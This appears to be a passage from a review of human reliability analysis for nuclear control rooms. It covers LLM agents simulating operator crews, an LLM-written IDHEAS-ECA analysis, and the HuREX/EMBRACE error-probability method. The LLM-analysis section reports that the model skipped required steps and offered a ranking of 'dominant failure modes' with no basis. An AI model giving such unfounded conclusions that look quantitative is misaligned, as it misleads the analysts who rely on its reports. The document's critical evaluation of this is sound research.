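Language models could perhaps play the operators if real crews are scarce. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TEAM-SimHRA* with the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Three agents, all running DeepSeek-V3.2, played crew members of different rank. In each round the software reported the next plant events from the historical record, and the agents spoke in turn. Another agent then read the conversation and scored five measures, including how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how much it suppressed dissent.

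A run passed if all the measures that applied to its accident fell within limits taken from the historical record.

| Accident | Runs | Runs with readable scores | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 30 | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| Chernobyl | 20 | 19 | 10 | 52.6% |

These pass rates measure face validity, which here means whether the simulated crew behaved roughly as the real one did. They are not human error probabilities (HEPs) or success rates for operators. Every failed run missed the limits on the same measure, the share of procedure-related decisions that were wrong. The scoring agent's values for this share ranged from 0% to 100% for each accident. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring and conclude that the simulation is better than the pass rates indicate.

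The bigger problem is that a hidden moderator agent checked after each round whether the crew had departed from its historical behavior and, if so, privately instructed an agent to return to it. In pilot runs without the moderator, agents found the right diagnosis or began to recover much earlier than the real crews. In the Three Mile Island runs, the moderator most often intervened to stop agents from working out a better explanation, mainly in rounds 9 to 12 of 15.

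Xiao and colleagues emphasize that the simulated crews in the passing runs took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, close to the historical 138 minutes. But the moderator corrected agents that reached it too soon, and the plant events followed the historical timetable, so this agreement is weak evidence that the agents think like operators. A new accident would have no historical record for the moderator to enforce, so the simulation would probably make crews look too competent.

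Simulated crews would be even less suitable as substitutes for real crews in a study of assistants. An agent built on a language model may be more likely or less likely than a person to accept another model's wrong answer, and nobody has measured the difference. The agents could still help researchers find conversations that go wrong and then try them with real crews.

### Analyses written by a language model

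A language model could also write the analysis. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents in which a steam generator tube ruptures and analyze them with IDHEAS-ECA. They gave it no plant data or procedures. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

The accident scenarios were technically coherent, although two of the pressure setpoints may not belong to the same plant design. The analysis was much weaker. It skipped the required scenario description, timeline and task analysis, and split actions that analysts normally model as one event. It gave some performance-influencing factors a positive effect, which the method doesn't allow. It also replaced interteam coordination with "teamwork", a mistake also found in the Nuclear AI Wiki.

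The most serious fault was the model's conclusion about "dominant failure modes". The experts objected that the model had no basis for ranking the failure modes, because it hadn't assessed the factors in the required way or calculated any human error probabilities. A hurried reader could easily mistake the ranking for a quantitative result.

One analysis by a 2025 model is weak evidence of how well current models would do, especially if they had the method's manual. But it does show why someone has to check the steps as well as the conclusion. In his later paper, Hildebrandt proposes giving the model one step at a time, each with required inputs, permitted sources and a condition for stopping. The model has to report a missing procedure excerpt instead of guessing, and a human reviewer has to accept the inputs before they count as part of the analysis. He illustrates the proposal with an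 example but doesn't test it. Even if it works, it can only make the use of existing data more orderly, and those data don't include the rate at which crews follow wrong advice.

### A database built from training sessions

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX project collects human reliability data on a large scale from the regular simulator training of licensed crews. Researchers use video, control logs and plant readings to break each session into small tasks, and mark each task as a success or a failure. A task counts as a failure only if the operator departed from the procedure and this contributed to a bad result, such as operating the wrong equipment or moving to the wrong procedure. According to Kim, the first round produced 10,768 data points from 223 sessions, and the second produced 44,585 from 168 sessions in a digital control room.

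The second round has about 265 data points per session, and all the points in a session come from the same crew and accident. A correlation of 0.01 between points in the same session would reduce the 44,585 points to the equivalent of about 12,000 independent ones, which is still a large sample by HRA standards.

*The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning these data into human error probabilities. The method assigns a basic error probability to each of 22 types of small task, such as 0.00011 for reading a simple value, 0.00216 for diagnosing, and 0.00562 for transferring to another procedure. For each failure event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the relevant tasks by weights for conditions such as stress, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the probability that the crew fails to correct the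 error.

A separate term covers acting too late. With Tₐ for the time available, Tᵣ for the time required, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

probability of acting too late = 1 − Φ(ln(Tₐ/Tᵣ) / 0.3403)

The constant describes how much response times varied in the simulator. If a crew needs 10 minutes and has 30, the result is 0.0006. The crew has to make a diagnosis, transfer to another procedure and operate one simple control (0.00184). The basic probabilities for these tasks add up to 0.0096. If conditions are normal and the crew fails to correct 20% of its errors, an invented figure, the cognitive part is 0.0019. Adding the 0.0006 gives a human error probability (HEP) of about 0.0025. For an HEP of this size, EMBRACE puts the 95th percentile at seven times the median. If 0.0025 is the median, the 90% range runs from about 0.0004 to 0.018, which is wide even though the method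 draws on tens of thousands of data points.

Researchers could extend this approach to assistants by adding task types such as asking a question, checking an answer against the procedure, and acting on it. They would need the same kind of records as the field logs described earlier. They would also need to redefine failure, because operators may consult an assistant when no procedure fits, and then there may be no instruction to depart from. Reviewers would have to decide which actions are acceptable before each session.

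If the same alarm prompts two actions and the crew misses the first, EMBRACE adds a term of 0.5 to the dependence calculation for the second, because the crew may dismiss the alarm again. An analyst could treat a language model's answer that prompts two actions in the same way, though the value of 0.5 would need testing.

In Kim's experience, many errors in small tasks never led to a failure of the larger one, so accepting a wrong answer shouldn't automatically count as a human failure event. Kim's operators in training were also somewhat careless with small tasks that had no direct effect on plant safety, and they might accept an assistant's answers more casually in training than at work.

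To update IDHEAS-ECA for digital control rooms, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to reexamine data from HuREX and from a program of simplified experiments to assess the effects of self-checking, peer-checking and automation.

Wrong advice would still be scarce. If crews in 168 sessions each consulted an assistant five times and 5% of its answers were wrong, the whole project would record 42 wrong answers. Researchers would have to add more, as in a reliance drill. Bye suggests giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert, which he calls a wild idea. In a training simulator, this would also supply the missing cases of wrong advice.
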